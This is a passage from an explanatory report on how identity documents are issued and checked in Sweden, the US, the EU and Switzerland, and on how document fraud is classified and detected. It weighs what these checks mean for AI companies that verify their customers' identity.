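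The banks' cards also reached their own customers first. Allowing for people who had both a bank card and a licence, AB ID-kort estimated in 1974 that one to two million adults still had no proper identification. They were mainly housewives, pensioners and people who still received their wages in cash. The company planned to give them cards soon, which in most cases also meant opening a bank account.

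### Proving identity at the counter

Customers proved their identity for the new cards in different ways. A clerk might recognise the customer, look at a driving licence or some account papers, or take the word of a friend who came along with an identity document. Banks used these routines from the 1960s into the 2000s, though they tightened them over time. The cards looked the same whichever routine the clerk had used, so an AI company can't tell from a photograph of a card how its holder was identified.

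The later standard covered the card's technical quality in one document and how it was issued in another. 2017 års ID-kortsutredning explains that the issuing rules in force in 2019 were minimum requirements and that each bank could add its own. An applicant normally had to show another Swedish identity document. An earlier SIS-marked card was accepted for up to three months after it expired, but a foreign passport wasn't enough. Applicants could bring their own photograph, as long as it was a good likeness.

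Applicants without an acceptable identity document could have someone vouch for them. The bank checked the applicant's details against the population register, and a credible person came with the applicant, showed their own identity document and signed a statement confirming who the applicant was. For applicants under 18, this person had to be a guardian. For adults, the standard did not require a relative. The register could confirm that a person with that name and number existed, but the bank relied on the voucher alone to establish that the applicant was that person.

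Some parents have exploited this by vouching that an impostor was their adult child. The impostor received a genuine card in the child's name and could use it to take out loans and credit cards. Limiting vouching to close relatives does not prevent this fraud, because the register correctly lists the person vouching as the child's parent. Like the stranger with Maria's birth certificate, the impostor would pass an AI company's check.

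### Residents without a card

Around 2005, the banks tightened their vouching rules because they had been paying compensation to victims of identity fraud. From then on, they let only close relatives vouch for an applicant, and only if they could verify the relationship. In practice, this meant parents and adult children. The relative also needed a valid Swedish identity document. In 2007, Svensk Kassaservice, a state-owned cashier service that issued cards to people without a bank, adopted the same rule.

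Swedish citizens who couldn't bring a suitable relative could still get a passport or the national identity card that the police introduced in October 2005, but foreign citizens could get neither. For example, an engineer from India who had lived and paid taxes in Gothenburg for years, but whose parents lived in Pune, couldn't get a Swedish identity document without already having one. Without such a document, it could be difficult to open a bank account or even collect a parcel.

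The banks had acted reasonably from their own point of view. They might have to pay compensation if they issued a card wrongly, but they would lose at most a customer if they refused one, and no law obliged them to issue cards to anyone. Immigrants were excluded because of the rules that Swedish banks chose, and because no one had a duty to serve the people the banks turned away. In Norway and Denmark, immigrants could get a bank's identity card with a residence permit and a foreign passport, so a system of bank-issued cards didn't have to exclude them.

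The government eventually gave that duty to the Swedish Tax Agency, which also keeps the population register. The agency issued its first cards in June 2009, according to its page *Check someone else's ID card*. Some people still couldn't get one. The agency allowed certain public officials to vouch for people they dealt with professionally, but some officials refused because they couldn't be completely certain or didn't have time to accompany every applicant. Several thousand people still had no card in 2010.

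The Swedish Tax Agency currently issues identity cards to registered residents aged 13 or over, and photographs applicants itself. Applicants can prove their identity with an approved document, with a residence permit that the agency checks against the migration authority's records, or by bringing someone to vouch for them. That person can be a spouse, cohabiting partner, parent, child, sibling or grandparent, or someone who has employed them for at least a year. If applicants can do none of these, the agency may consider any other papers they have. Applicants it turns down can appeal to an administrative court.

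The state had some better evidence than the banks, especially the migration records. But it let more kinds of people vouch for an applicant than the banks had since 2005, and so took on some of the risk the banks had refused. This was probably unavoidable, because an issuer that has to serve everyone will meet applicants who have no good proof of who they are.

### BankID

Sweden's largest banks launched BankID, an electronic ID, in 2003. Most users have it as a phone app, which they unlock with a code to log in to their bank, sign a contract or apply for parental benefit. In 2019, seven banks owned Finansiell ID-Teknik, the company that develops BankID. Swedes used BankID about 3.3 billion times in 2018 and 7.9 billion times in 2025, according to Realtid's *Fiasko hotar statens utmanare till Bank-id* (2026).

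As with the cards, the banks built BankID, their electronic identification system, before the state became involved. The state did not create an authority to oversee electronic identification until 2011. The inquiry 2017 års ID-kortsutredning found that in 2019 there was still no law on what an applicant must prove to obtain an electronic ID. The government's digital agency had requirements for four levels of trust. It had never examined BankID against them, but considered it equivalent to the third level.

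A person must be a bank customer and have a Swedish personal number to get BankID. In autumn 2021 the banks introduced a way to issue it remotely, with an extra check of the customer's passport or national identity card, which Finance Sweden describes as a measure against fraud. Both documents contain a chip that software can verify remotely. But the police issue them only to Swedish citizens, and the Tax Agency's card and the driving licence lack that chip.

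In January 2022, The Local asked ten banks how foreign customers could get their first BankID, for its article *Which Swedish banks still let foreign citizens apply for a BankID?* Sparbanken Syd and ICA Banken required a Swedish passport or national identity card. ICA Banken said that it couldn't check customers' identity at an office as other banks did. Handelsbanken, SEB, Swedbank and Länsförsäkringar let customers visit a branch and show other Swedish identity documents, such as the Tax Agency's card. Ålandsbanken asked every new user to come in person. Whether a foreign resident with the Tax Agency's card could get a BankID therefore depended on the bank, although all these banks issued the same BankID.

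AI companies that check customers only through a camera are in much the same position as ICA Banken. They have no office to send people to, so they can either accept a weaker document or turn its holder away.

The new rules also reversed the relationship between the banks and the state. In the 1970s, public authorities recognised cards because the banks had approved them. Finance Sweden says the banks' identity checks now depend on the state guaranteeing the person's identity, and it wants the state to do so for everyone who lives in Sweden permanently.

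### The state's electronic identification

On 1 December 2026, the Swedish state launched its own electronic identification, Sverige-id. The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, noted in its *Payments Report 2026* (2026) that EU law requires every member state to offer one at the highest level of trust, and that Sweden lacked one. Parliament opened Sverige-id to Swedish citizens and to foreigners registered as resident, from the year they turn nine, according to the Riksdag's *A national e-identification to be introduced*. The bill that a Riksdag committee recommended requires applicants to appear in person and let the police take their fingerprints and photograph their face.

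Sverige-id had a poor start. The Tax Agency, the Social Insurance Agency and the Transport Administration had all asked for exemptions from the technical system that public bodies must use to accept it. The Tax Agency estimated that connecting its services through that system would take two years, compared with a couple of weeks through its own infrastructure. Private companies cannot connect yet, Realtid reports, so an AI company couldn't currently accept Sverige-id. Banks have no general duty to accept it.

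The state had already tried something similar on a smaller scale. The Tax Agency's identity card has contained an electronic ID since 2009, and the current version meets the highest Swedish level of trust, one above BankID's. In practice, people use this electronic ID only to identify themselves to the Tax Agency. Its extra security made little difference because Swedes already had BankID and the banks never accepted the agency's version.

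The finance ministry's memorandum *Avveckling av Skatteverkets id-kortsverksamhet* (2026) proposes that the Tax Agency stop taking applications for that card on 1 March 2027. Existing cards would stay valid until they expire. About 143,000 people applied for one in 2025, and the work cost roughly 670 kronor per applicant, against a fee of 400. Staff have left because of uncertainty about the card's future, consultants now handle the cases, and nobody bid for a new contract to supply the photographic equipment.

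The ministry expects foreign residents to get a card that carries Sverige-id from the police instead. People who work in Sweden temporarily and don't register as residents cannot get one for now, so the new arrangement also leaves a gap, though a much narrower one than in 2007.

### Whether the banks did the state's job well

The banks can reasonably argue that they did what the state would not. They asked the authorities to take part in 1963 and supported public supervision in the 1970s. Within a few years they gave most adults a usable card, although no law required people to carry one. Their cards may have been harder to forge than the state's main identity document. Swedish passports were relatively easy to forge, so for several years they didn't count as proof of identity, until the state introduced a more secure version in 1998.

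The banks did not try to keep the role either. Finansiell ID-Teknik's *Remissvar på betänkande Ett säkert statligt ID-kort* (2019) urged the government to carry out all of the inquiry's proposals, including a state electronic identification that would compete with the company's own product. Finansinspektionen's *Ett säkert statligt ID-kort* (2019), the financial supervisor's response, also backed the proposals and called for quick action because of the security flaws the inquiry had described.

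The banks' record is much worse on access. They served their customers well and tightened the rules when fraud began to cost them money, but the people they excluded had no legal recourse. A public issuer can also exclude people, as the Tax Agency did in its first year, but the government is then responsible for fixing the problem.

2017 års ID-kortsutredning found no statistics on fraud committed with forged, stolen or wrongly issued documents, so it is hard to judge whether the banks identified people less accurately than the state did. Someone who falsely vouched for an applicant could deceive a tax official as well as a bank clerk. Finansdepartementet blames much of the misuse on the number of accepted documents, which come from different issuers and are not equally secure. But three of those issuers, the police, the Tax Agency and the Transport Agency, belong to the state. Sweden's experience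 therefore gives little support to the idea that a government-issued document always rests on better proof of identity than a private one.

### Bank cards and the government-issued rule

Anthropic and OpenAI will presumably reject a Swedish bank's identity card because a private company issues it rather than the government, even though the card has a photograph, follows a national standard and is accepted by Swedish authorities as proof of identity. BankID won't work either, because both companies require a physical document. Few people will be affected, since SIS-marked cards like these made up only 1–2% of the identity documents issued each year by 2019, and most Swedes also have a passport or driving licence.

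The rule is also less strict than it looks. The Swedish Tax Agency still accepts a valid SIS-marked bank card as proof of identity from people applying for the agency's own identity card. In 2019 the police also accepted certified identity cards from passport applicants. For many older Swedes, the chain of documents behind today's passport probably starts with a card issued by a bank or post office in the early 1970s.

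When an AI company rejects a bank-issued identity card, the holder can therefore take it to a service centre that handles the Tax Agency's cards, pay 400 kronor and collect a government-issued card about two weeks later. If the bank gave its card to an impostor, the agency may well repeat the mistake, and the AI company will see only the agency named as issuer on the new card.

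## Differences between issuers and the weakest accepted document

Public issuers follow different rules outside Sweden too. State governments issue all American driving licences and member countries issue all EU national identity cards, but some of these documents are based on much better proof of identity than others. An AI company that accepts documents from most of the world therefore relies on issuers' identity checks that vary widely in quality.

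### American driving licences

Americans have no national identity card and mostly use a driving licence or a similar card from their state. Some of the September 11 hijackers had obtained licences fraudulently, and Congress responded with the REAL ID Act of 2005, which sets minimum standards for issuing licences. States may ignore the standards, but federal agencies must then refuse their licences at airport checkpoints, federal buildings and nuclear power plants.

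Department of Homeland Security regulations (2025) require an applicant to show a passport, a certified birth certificate, a permanent resident card or one of a few similar documents. The applicant must also prove a Social Security number, an address and lawful presence. The state must check these documents with the offices that issued them. It must also photograph every applicant and keep the picture, even if it refuses to issue the card.

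Many states objected to the cost or the loss of privacy. By July 2012, 17 of them had passed laws against REAL ID, according to *Driver's License Security* (2012), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. The deadline moved from May 2008 to 2011, then to 2013, and eventually to 7 May 2025. TSA, the agency that screens air passengers, estimated in *Minimum Standards for Driver's Licenses and Identification Cards Acceptable by Federal Agencies* (2025) that only about 56% of the cards in circulation met the standard in January 2024, and fewer than 40% did in 22 states. It therefore allowed federal bodies to phase in enforcement until 5 May 2027, 22 years after Congress passed the Act.

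Differences between states remain large. Only 28% of Pennsylvanians had switched to a REAL ID-compliant card by May 2025, according to WHYY's *REAL ID enforcement has begun. Here's what Pennsylvania residents need to know*. A year later, more than half of eligible New Yorkers had one, as The Post-Journal's *Majority of New Yorkers are Real ID compliant* (2026) reported. At airports, 95–99% of travellers now show a compliant licence or another accepted document, such as a passport, according to Biometric Update's *TSA says new ConfirmID system boosts REAL ID use at airports*. That figure covers only people who fly, many of whom carry passports. Travellers without an accepted document can pay $45 for a separate identity check.

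OpenAI and Anthropic accept driving licences and don't appear to distinguish compliant ones from the rest. This may matter less than it seems, because a non-compliant licence isn't necessarily a badly checked one. The holder may never have brought in the extra papers, and all the states were already checking Social Security numbers online by 2012. But as with Swedish bank cards, the licence doesn't show which checks the issuer made.

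A compliant card isn't conclusive either. States may make exceptions for people who lack the usual papers for reasons beyond their control. The regulations require the state to note this in the applicant's record, but an AI company can't see that record. They also let states issue licences that protect the identities of people working for criminal justice agencies, and these must look like any other licence.

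A REAL ID also doesn't prove citizenship. States can issue one to a foreigner who is in the country lawfully, and the holder keeps the card if that status changes. Immigration officers detained Leo Garcia Venegas, a construction worker and US citizen, three times despite his REAL ID. Reason's *In Lawsuit Over Construction Raids, DHS Official Testifies ICE Agents Can't Trust REAL IDs* (2026) reports that a Homeland Security official testified in his case, in a federal court in Alabama in May 2026, that the card "can be unreliable to confirm U.S. citizenship". The judge asked why airports accepted it. One answer is that airport staff need to know who a passenger is, not whether they are a citizen. But Venegas also testified that the officers had called his licence a fake, and a better standard for issuing cards doesn't help someone whose genuine card an inspector refuses to accept.

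States have made slow progress on catching people who hold licences in two states. In 2012, officials in all 11 states that GAO contacted said they couldn't consistently tell whether an applicant's identity already belonged to a licence holder in another state. The states have since built a shared check, but it can't catch a second licence when one of the two states hasn't joined. Nevada became the 47th state to join in November 2026, according to the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, AAMVA (2026), which runs the check. California was expected to join last, according to a presentation to the California State Assembly (2026). The Washington Examiner's *California to hand over driver's license data after DHS threats* (2026) reports that California was preparing to hand over its data after threats from the federal government, and that immigrant groups fear the records will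 reveal who has no Social Security number.

### The European card standard

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1157* (2019) has applied since 2 August 2021 and gives national identity cards a common format, with a chip that holds the owner's facial image and fingerprints. The cards it replaces range from modern chip cards to Italy's paper card, which has no machine-readable zone (the lines of characters that a scanner reads at a border). EU citizens can travel within the Union on any member state's card, so one country's weak card was a problem for every country. A forger who wanted to get someone into Germany could copy whichever member state's card was easiest.

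About 200 million of these cards existed in 2021, according to the encyclopedia article *National identity cards in the European Economic Area and Switzerland*, so replacing them takes time. Cards that lack a working machine-readable zone or fall below the international minimum for security ceased to be valid when they expired or on 3 August 2026, whichever came first. Other cards that don't meet the new standard have until 3 August 2031. People who were 70 or older in August 2021 are an exception and may keep a reasonably secure card until it expires.

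Automated checks can miss these cut-off dates. Italian paper cards stopped being valid for travel abroad in August 2026, regardless of their printed expiry date, according to 9colonne's *Italian paper ID card for foreign travel will no longer be valid*. Software that only compares the printed date with today's would still treat a card marked 2028 as current.

The EU's Court of Justice held the regulation invalid because the legislators had adopted it on the wrong legal basis, as the European Commission (2024) explained when it proposed a replacement. A 2025 Council regulation now governs the phase-out, so the standard remains in force.

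Denmark and Ireland issue no national identity card. The other member states decide for themselves how to keep their population registers and, for the most part, what an applicant has to show. According to the European Parliament's *Security of identity cards of Union citizens and of residence documents* (2019), the rules cover only cards that member states issue to their nationals and certain residence documents. Swedish bank cards fall outside them, and so, it seems, does the Swedish Tax Agency's card, which foreigners can get. The new cards are harder to forge, but their common design is little evidence of how carefully each country identified the holder.

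### Switzerland's two votes

Swiss voters have decided twice who should issue an electronic identity. In March 2021 about 64% of them rejected a law under which private companies would have issued it. Its supporters wanted a standard national scheme of the kind other countries already had. The opponents included the Social Democrats, the Greens, digital activists and consumer advocates, according to Heise's *Switzerland*. Many feared that private firms would hold citizens' data. The Swiss government's *e-ID Act* gives private issuance as the main reason for the defeat.

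The government came back with a free, optional e-ID issued by the state itself. Supporters pointed to uses such as ordering a driving licence online or proving one's age in a shop. Voters approved the law on 28 September 2025 with 50.39% in favour on a turnout of 49.55%, according to the Swiss government's *e-ID law approved at the ballot box* (2025). Le News' *Swiss voters back digital IDs and homeowner tax reform* (2025) reported that only seven and a half cantons were in favour, but an ordinary law doesn't need a majority of cantons. Without the votes of Swiss citizens abroad, support would have been 50.14%, according to SwissCommunity's *Switzerland to introduce e-ID*.

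Nearly the whole political establishment had backed the law, but the right-wing Swiss People's Party, a small Christian party and part of the Pirate Party opposed it. Opponents attributed the close result to distrust of politics and the state. In February 2026 the Swiss government announced changes to data protection, transparency and security to address their criticisms (*Strengthening acceptance of e-ID with additional measures*, 2026).

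Support rose from about 36% in the first vote to just over 50% in the second, but the two schemes differed in more than their issuer, so state issuance explains only part of the change. The arguments were mostly about who would control the data. Hardly anyone seems to have asked whether a company or a government office would be better at telling one applicant from another, which an AI company relying on the identity check would need to know.

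### Genuine cards on false papers

A criminal who can't forge a passport can try to get a real one. In August 2023, Britain's National Crime Agency described a gang that had done this for years. Its members looked for vulnerable people, often with drink or drug problems, who resembled the gang's clients and were about the same age. They paid these people for their expired passports and applied for new ones in their names, but with the clients' photographs. Other people took money to countersign the forms. The Passport Office then issued genuine passports, which the gang sold for up to £20,000 each.

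One of the men, Anthony Beard, admitted supplying more than 70 of them, and investigators believed he had been in the business for 20 years. The customers included two murderers and several drug traffickers.

Such a passport passes every later test, just like the card issued to the stranger who had Maria's birth certificate. Even the data on the passport's chip carries a valid government signature.

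In a similar American test, GAO staff took counterfeit birth certificates and counterfeit out-of-state licences to licensing offices in three states and obtained genuine licences in all three. They had picked states with known weaknesses, so the result doesn't give a national failure rate. Clerks struggle to spot such forgeries because there were thousands of versions of the American birth certificate, and a clerk in one state can't be expected to know how every county in another state printed them in, say, 1974.

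Fifteen states placed virtually no restrictions on who could order a birth certificate, so a criminal may not need to forge one. In later guidance, the federal government told states to train staff to inspect these certificates and compare them with other documents. Current regulations also require states to verify birth certificates, electronically where the records are available.

The birth certificate is a weak point in many other countries too. At least 90 of 175 countries require everyone to present one when registering for the national identity system, according to the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset*. A birth certificate normally has no photograph, so it can show that a person was born but not that the applicant is that person.

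Better checks on source documents work, but they also change what criminals do. One state told GAO that about 75% of its licence fraud had involved counterfeit Social Security cards before it began checking the numbers online. Such counterfeits then declined sharply, and criminals turned to stealing the complete identities of real people, whose numbers passed the check. States responded by using facial recognition to compare each new photograph with those already on file. One state credited this with about 6,200 investigations and 1,700 arrests in roughly two years. Facial recognition also exposed licensing staff who had been selling licences in other people's names for $7,500 to $12,500 each.

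American states can also pass on each other's mistakes, as the Swedish Tax Agency can pass on a bank's. States accept each other's REAL IDs as source documents. The state that receives the card has to verify it with the state that issued it, but the issuing state's records will show the card as valid even if an impostor holds it.

### The weakest-issuer argument

Suppose a provider accepts documents from 50 countries. In 49 of them, a genuine document in a false identity costs £20,000, and in the other it costs £500. An applicant who can choose freely will pay £500, so the average cost of over £19,600 is irrelevant to them.

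More generally, the strength of the check against such an applicant is the lowest cost of getting a usable false identity from any accepted issuer. Adding another issuer can lower this cost but never raise it. Making the British passport more secure has no effect while a cheaper document is on the list, and removing the cheapest document raises the cost only to that of the next cheapest.

The evidence for this is indirect. Americans who used a victim's identity in a state where the victim had no licence chose a place where nobody would notice. But the gang's British customers paid up to £20,000 although cheaper passports probably existed. They wanted documents that would get them across borders, and they may not have known a reliable seller abroad. An applicant for an AI account has an easier task, because a camera check involves no border guard who might speak to them in the language of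 their supposed home country.

Most people who might misuse a model can't freely choose the weakest document either. A bored teenager won't find a corrupt registrar on another continent, so the check may well stop him. But against organised groups with money and contacts, the check is only as strong as the weakest document accepted, and providers have most reason to fear these groups.

Document fraud is also only one way to get past an identity check. If someone will pass the check with his own passport and sell the account for £100, it makes no difference whether fraudulently obtaining the weakest accepted document costs £500 or £20,000. A provider should therefore tighten its list of accepted documents only until document fraud costs more than the cheapest other route.

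### Scoring countries, requiring chips and asking for more

A provider could respond by treating documents differently according to the issuing country. It could accept a passport from a careful issuer and ask for more evidence, or give less access, when the issuer is known to be lax. This would help against the £500 document if the provider knew which one it was. But good figures on wrongly issued documents are hard to find even in rich countries. Sweden's government inquiry found none, and the GAO said that the extent of American licence fraud was hard to determine. A provider would probably end up scoring countries by general reputation, and if that score favoured British passports, Beard's customers would have been rated very well.

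Scoring applicants by country also penalizes many honest people for each impostor it catches. Suppose one in 1,000 applicants with one country's document is an impostor, compared with one in 10,000 elsewhere. Applicants with that country's document are ten times as likely to be impostors, but a provider that refuses them all turns away 999 honest people for every impostor.

Requiring a chip is a cleaner rule, since software can check that the issuer signed the data and that nobody has altered it. This should stop most forgers, as long as the customer's phone reads the chip instead of photographing the card. It would not catch Beard's passports, whose chips were genuine too. The rule would also exclude many people. The World Bank knew of at least 100 countries out of 175 whose identity cards had a chip, and at least 14 that issued paper credentials. American driving licences generally have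 no chip of this kind, so an American without a passport would fail too.

The provider can also check a second source, such as a government database, a bank account or an employer. How much this adds depends on whether the sources are independent. If each is wrong about one applicant in 100 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about one in 10,000. But if the applicant used the first document to obtain the second, for example by opening a bank account with a fraudulently obtained passport, the second will usually repeat the first one's error, and the figure stays close to one in 100.

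Countries with the weakest documents also have the fewest other sources to check them against. According to the World Bank, around 635 million people live in countries where nobody can verify an identity digitally. Where a database exists, it may confirm only that a person with that name and number is real. The American photo archives could do more because they showed when the same face appeared under two names, but an AI company in another country can't search them.

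### People with weak documents or none

About 800 million people, one in ten worldwide, have no official proof of identity, compared with 850 million in 2021 and a billion in 2017, according to the World Bank presentation *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone* (Eichholtzer, 2026). The World Bank's *Global progress in identification* reports that over half of the 800 million are children with unregistered births, so fewer than 400 million are adults.

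Identification is very unevenly spread. Biometric Update's *Major financial inclusion progress made since 2011, World Bank says* reported that about 95% of adults in low- and middle-income countries now have it, but in Sub-Saharan Africa the share is around 80%. The World Bank counts nine countries there below 70%. In Niger, men are up to 20 percentage points more likely than women to have identification. When an earlier World Bank survey asked adults in low-income countries why they had no identification, 46% mentioned the documents required to get it. Stricter rules on source documents, which make a card more trustworthy, can therefore also make it harder to get.

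Few people without identification are trying to buy API access. About 41% of adults without it say they can't buy a SIM card. For AI companies, the larger group is probably people who have an official document that a strict provider wouldn't accept. A programmer in Kampala with a valid national identity card but no passport may be well identified by local standards and would still fail a rule that requires a passport chip. Switching to digital documents wouldn't help everyone either, since Eichholtzer estimates that more than 2.8 billion people lack access to a digital identity they can use online.

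AI companies could keep the harm small by accepting weaker documents for ordinary uses, such as help with a school essay, and asking for stronger evidence only where the access is dangerous. This would still burden people such as a security researcher in Kampala who needs the restricted tools for honest work and has to prove it some other way, perhaps through an employer or a record of reported vulnerabilities.

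## How identity documents are forged or misused, and how this is detected

After deciding which documents to accept, a provider must judge whether the one shown on camera is genuine and belongs to the customer. Border guards and forensic laboratories have made the same judgment for decades. Their records give some idea of which kinds of fraud are common, but are much less informative about how often fraud succeeds.

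### Types of document fraud

There are five main ways to cheat with an identity document such as Maria's card. A forger could make a counterfeit, which is an imitation produced from scratch. He could make an altered document by replacing the photograph on the genuine card. He could also add Maria's details to a stolen blank, a genuine card that went missing from the factory or the issuing office before anyone filled it in. The other two ways need no forger. The stranger with Maria's birth certificate obtained a genuine document by deception, and the sister's trick was impostor use.

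Police forces classify these types of fraud differently. ECID's *Statistisch jaaroverzicht 2023* (2024), the yearly statistics of a Dutch police centre for identity fraud, has three main categories: counterfeit, altered and authentic. "Authentic" includes impostor use, documents obtained by deception, and documents with a morphed photograph, which blends two faces to resemble both people. Austria's list, which EMN Netherlands (2018) reproduces, has separate categories for impostors, substituted photographs and stolen blanks for visas and residence permits. Both countries also record fantasy documents, which are official-looking papers of a kind that no state issues.

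### Recent counts

The table compares the Dutch figures with newer ones from *Vedlegg*, the Norwegian police's statistics for 2025, and with a 2022 breakdown from Frontex, the EU's border agency.

| | Netherlands, 2023 (ECID) | Norway, 2025 (Politiet) | EU borders and travel within the Schengen area, 2022 (Frontex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents detected | 4,598 | 673 | 26,249 |
| Counterfeit | 64% | 52% | 64% |
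| Altered | 25% | 27% | Within the remaining 21% |
| Genuine, used by an impostor | 9%, together with those obtained by deception | 7% | 15% |
| Genuine, obtained by deception | Included above | 9%, all of them visas | Within the remaining 21% |
| Other or unspecified | 2% | 5% | Within the remaining 21% |

Counterfeits are the largest category in all three columns. The Dutch share is somewhat inflated because the total includes 748 "means of payment", many of them fake banknotes. If all 748 were counterfeit, counterfeits made up about 57% of the other documents.

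None of the three counts lists stolen blanks separately, but they are probably rare. In a French count from the early 2000s, 2 of 612 misused French passports were stolen blanks, while 445 were altered and 23 were counterfeit. Since then, forgers seem to have moved from altering documents to counterfeiting them, presumably because photographs in newer documents are harder to replace and good printing has become cheaper.

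The most common types of fraud also depend on the kind of document. Frontex reports that 67% of the fraudulent identity cards border guards found on entry to the EU in 2022 were counterfeit. With passports, the most common fraud was impostor use, at 28%. About half of the fraudulent visas were genuine but obtained by deception. An AI company that accepts both passports and identity cards should therefore expect different types of fraud with each.

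Frontex's *An integrated approach to combat document and identity fraud* (2024) gives only totals for 2023: 17,424 people with 22,395 fraudulent documents at the external borders. According to VisasNews' *Fake documents, visa misuse and tighter checks*, Frontex expects in its 2026 risk analysis that smugglers will respond to Europe's new system for recording entries and exits with almost every kind of document fraud: fake documents, fraudulently obtained ones and genuine ones carried by impostors.

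### What the counts leave out

These figures count only the people who were caught. Suppose 500 travellers with counterfeits and 500 impostors arrive at a border, and the guards catch 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. The statistics will show 400 counterfeits and 100 impostors, although both were equally common. Nobody knows the real catch rates, because the people who got through were not recorded as having cheated.

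The Dutch figures depend heavily on where the police look. At the border, genuine documents made up 19% of those that ECID recorded. The share was 3% at its identity desks, which mostly examine documents that the police bring in, and below 1% in asylum cases. No suspect was present in 35% of the identity-desk cases, and an examiner can hardly tell that the wrong person was using a card without seeing that person. Asylum applicants nearly always show papers from their own countries, and two-thirds of their fraudulent papers were altered.

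The share of misused Dutch documents that were genuine differed just as much between the Netherlands and abroad. In the Netherlands, ECID recorded 495 misused Dutch documents, of which 33 were genuine, so impostors accounted for at most 7% of cases. Frontex reported another 310 from outside the Netherlands, mainly from German airports, and 120 of those (39%) were genuine documents used by impostors. A provider's estimate of how common impostors are would therefore depend on which figures it used.

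Fraud figures also depend on counting rules. The number of fraudulent documents recorded in Dutch asylum cases fell by 28% in 2023, mainly because ECID stopped counting lost and stolen documents unless it was clear that someone had used them for fraud.

It is also unclear how well these findings apply to AI accounts. Norway's police link most of their cases to irregular migration because they find so many of the documents at the border, although they also found many in cases of traffic offences, labour crime and theft. A person who wants API access doesn't go through a border check and may not need the physical document. Dutch authorities received 3,373 reports in 2025 of fraud with scans that people had submitted online, up from 2,208 the year before, according to DutchNews' *Online ID scans drive sharp rise in fraud reports* (2026). Border statistics don't measure this kind of fraud. Identity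 checks contribute to it, because every company that asks for a picture of a passport creates another copy that someone can steal.

Submitting planted fraudulent attempts, as GAO did with its counterfeit birth certificates, is one way to make up for the missing data. An AI company could test its own identity check this way, and would learn more from a few hundred planted attempts than from the border figures.

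### Printed and optical features

The oldest defence is to make a document from materials that an ordinary printer can't reproduce. Issuers use watermarks, fine line patterns, raised surfaces you can feel, images that shift when tilted, and inks that glow under ultraviolet light. A shop assistant can check some of these without tools, but others require equipment. The Romanian border police examine documents under white, ultraviolet and infrared light and through colour filters, according to World Border Congress' *Document fraud*.

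An inspector also must know what the genuine document looks like, which is difficult when there are thousands of designs. EU countries have shared images of genuine and fraudulent documents since 1998 through a system called FADO, as Biometric Update's *Frontex updates document fraud detection system with new technical standards* explains. Frontex and Interpol, the international police organisation, have built a similar reference library for officers at the passport counter. France tried this library at Lyon airport in 2022 and later extended it to all its border crossings.

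These features work well against counterfeits, and fairly well against alterations, because a photograph is hard to remove from a card without damaging something. They are weaker against forgeries made from stolen blanks, where the material is genuine and only the personal details are false. They do nothing against a genuine document that was obtained by deception or is used by an impostor.

An AI company gets even less from a document's physical security features, because it receives only a photograph. The photograph doesn't show how the surface feels or how the document looks under ultraviolet light, so most of these features can't be checked. "Checking a document and a face through a camera" covers the checks that are still possible and the problem of generated images.

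### The machine-readable zone

A passport's data page has two lines of capital letters, digits and filler symbols at the bottom. This machine-readable zone repeats the holder's name, nationality, date of birth and sex, and the document's number and expiry date. Software can compare it with the details printed above, which catches a forger who changed the date of birth there but not in the machine-readable zone.

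The zone also contains check digits, each calculated from the characters before it. The international passport standard illustrates this with the passport of an invented woman from the country of Utopia, whose document number is L898902C3. Letters first become numbers, from A = 10 to Z = 35, so L is 21 and C is 12. Each value is then multiplied by a weight, and the weights 7, 3 and 1 repeat along the line:

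| Character | L | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 2 | C | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 21 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Weight | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Product | 147 | 24 | 9 | 56 | 27 | 0 | 14 | 36 | 3 |

The products add up to 316. The check digit is the remainder after division by 10, which is 6.

If a scanner misreads one digit as another, the result always changes, because multiplying a difference of 1 to 9 by 7, 3 or 1 never gives a multiple of 10. Swapping two different neighbouring digits also changes the result, unless they differ by exactly 5. If a clerk types the first 8 and 9 in the wrong order, the sum becomes 318 and the check digit should be 8, so the software reports an error.

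It also misses some confusions between letters and digits. Typing a 1 instead of the L lowers the sum by 140, so the last digit is still 6 and the software accepts the wrong number.

These gaps are tolerable in a test for copying errors, but the check digit is close to useless as a test for forgery. A made-up number has a one in ten chance of matching a made-up check digit, and a forger can use the public rule to get the digit right every time. When verification software reports that a machine-readable zone is "valid", the characters are consistent with each other, but a passport office may never have issued the number.

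### The signed chip

A digital signature can show who wrote the data. The issuer keeps a secret number, called a private key, and uses it to compute a signature from the document's contents. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but producing a valid one requires, in practice, the private key.

Swedish passports have had a chip since October 2005. It stores the machine-readable zone and the holder's photograph and, in passports that people applied for from June 2009, fingerprints. To verify a chip like this with a phone, software goes through four steps:

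1. It reads the machine-readable zone with the camera and uses details from it to unlock the chip. This makes it difficult for a stranger on a train to read a passport through someone's bag.
2. It reads the data along with a list of hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a larger piece of data, and changing even one pixel of the photograph would produce a different one. The software computes the hashes again and compares them with the list.
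3. It tests the issuer's signature on the list, using a public key that comes in a certificate.
4. It tests whether the country's national key signed that certificate. The software must already have the public half of the national key from a source it trusts.

If all these steps succeed, the software has confirmed that the issuing state wrote this name, date of birth and photograph, and that nobody has changed them since. The fourth step is easy to neglect, but the others prove nothing without it, because a forger can create his own pair of keys and use them to sign any data.

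Forgers have tried to get past chips, though apparently not often. ECID examined 33 documents with chip fraud between January and mid-November 2023, compared with 48 in 2022. Of the 33, 23 had a false chip and eight had a simple tag that sent the reader to a website. The tag could fool someone who only checks whether the phone reacts, but not software that tests a signature. In the other two documents, someone had removed or deliberately damaged the chip. The low numbers may mean that chips deter forgers, or that few inspectors read the chips.

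The two missing or broken chips point to a practical difficulty, because chips also fail in honest people's passports. A provider has to decide what to do when the phone gets no response. Accepting a photograph of the page instead would let a forger leave out the chip and face an easier check, but refusing everyone whose chip has failed would turn away honest customers. Asking those customers for a second document would be a sensible compromise.

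A valid signature doesn't prove that the chip is the original either. Someone who has read the data on Maria's chip could copy that data, signature included, to another chip. Many passports therefore contain a second private key that never leaves the chip. The phone sends a random number for the chip to sign, and a copy can't produce the right signature without the key. The standard makes this protection optional, but even without it, a copied chip is useful only to someone who can pass for Maria, because the copy includes her photograph.

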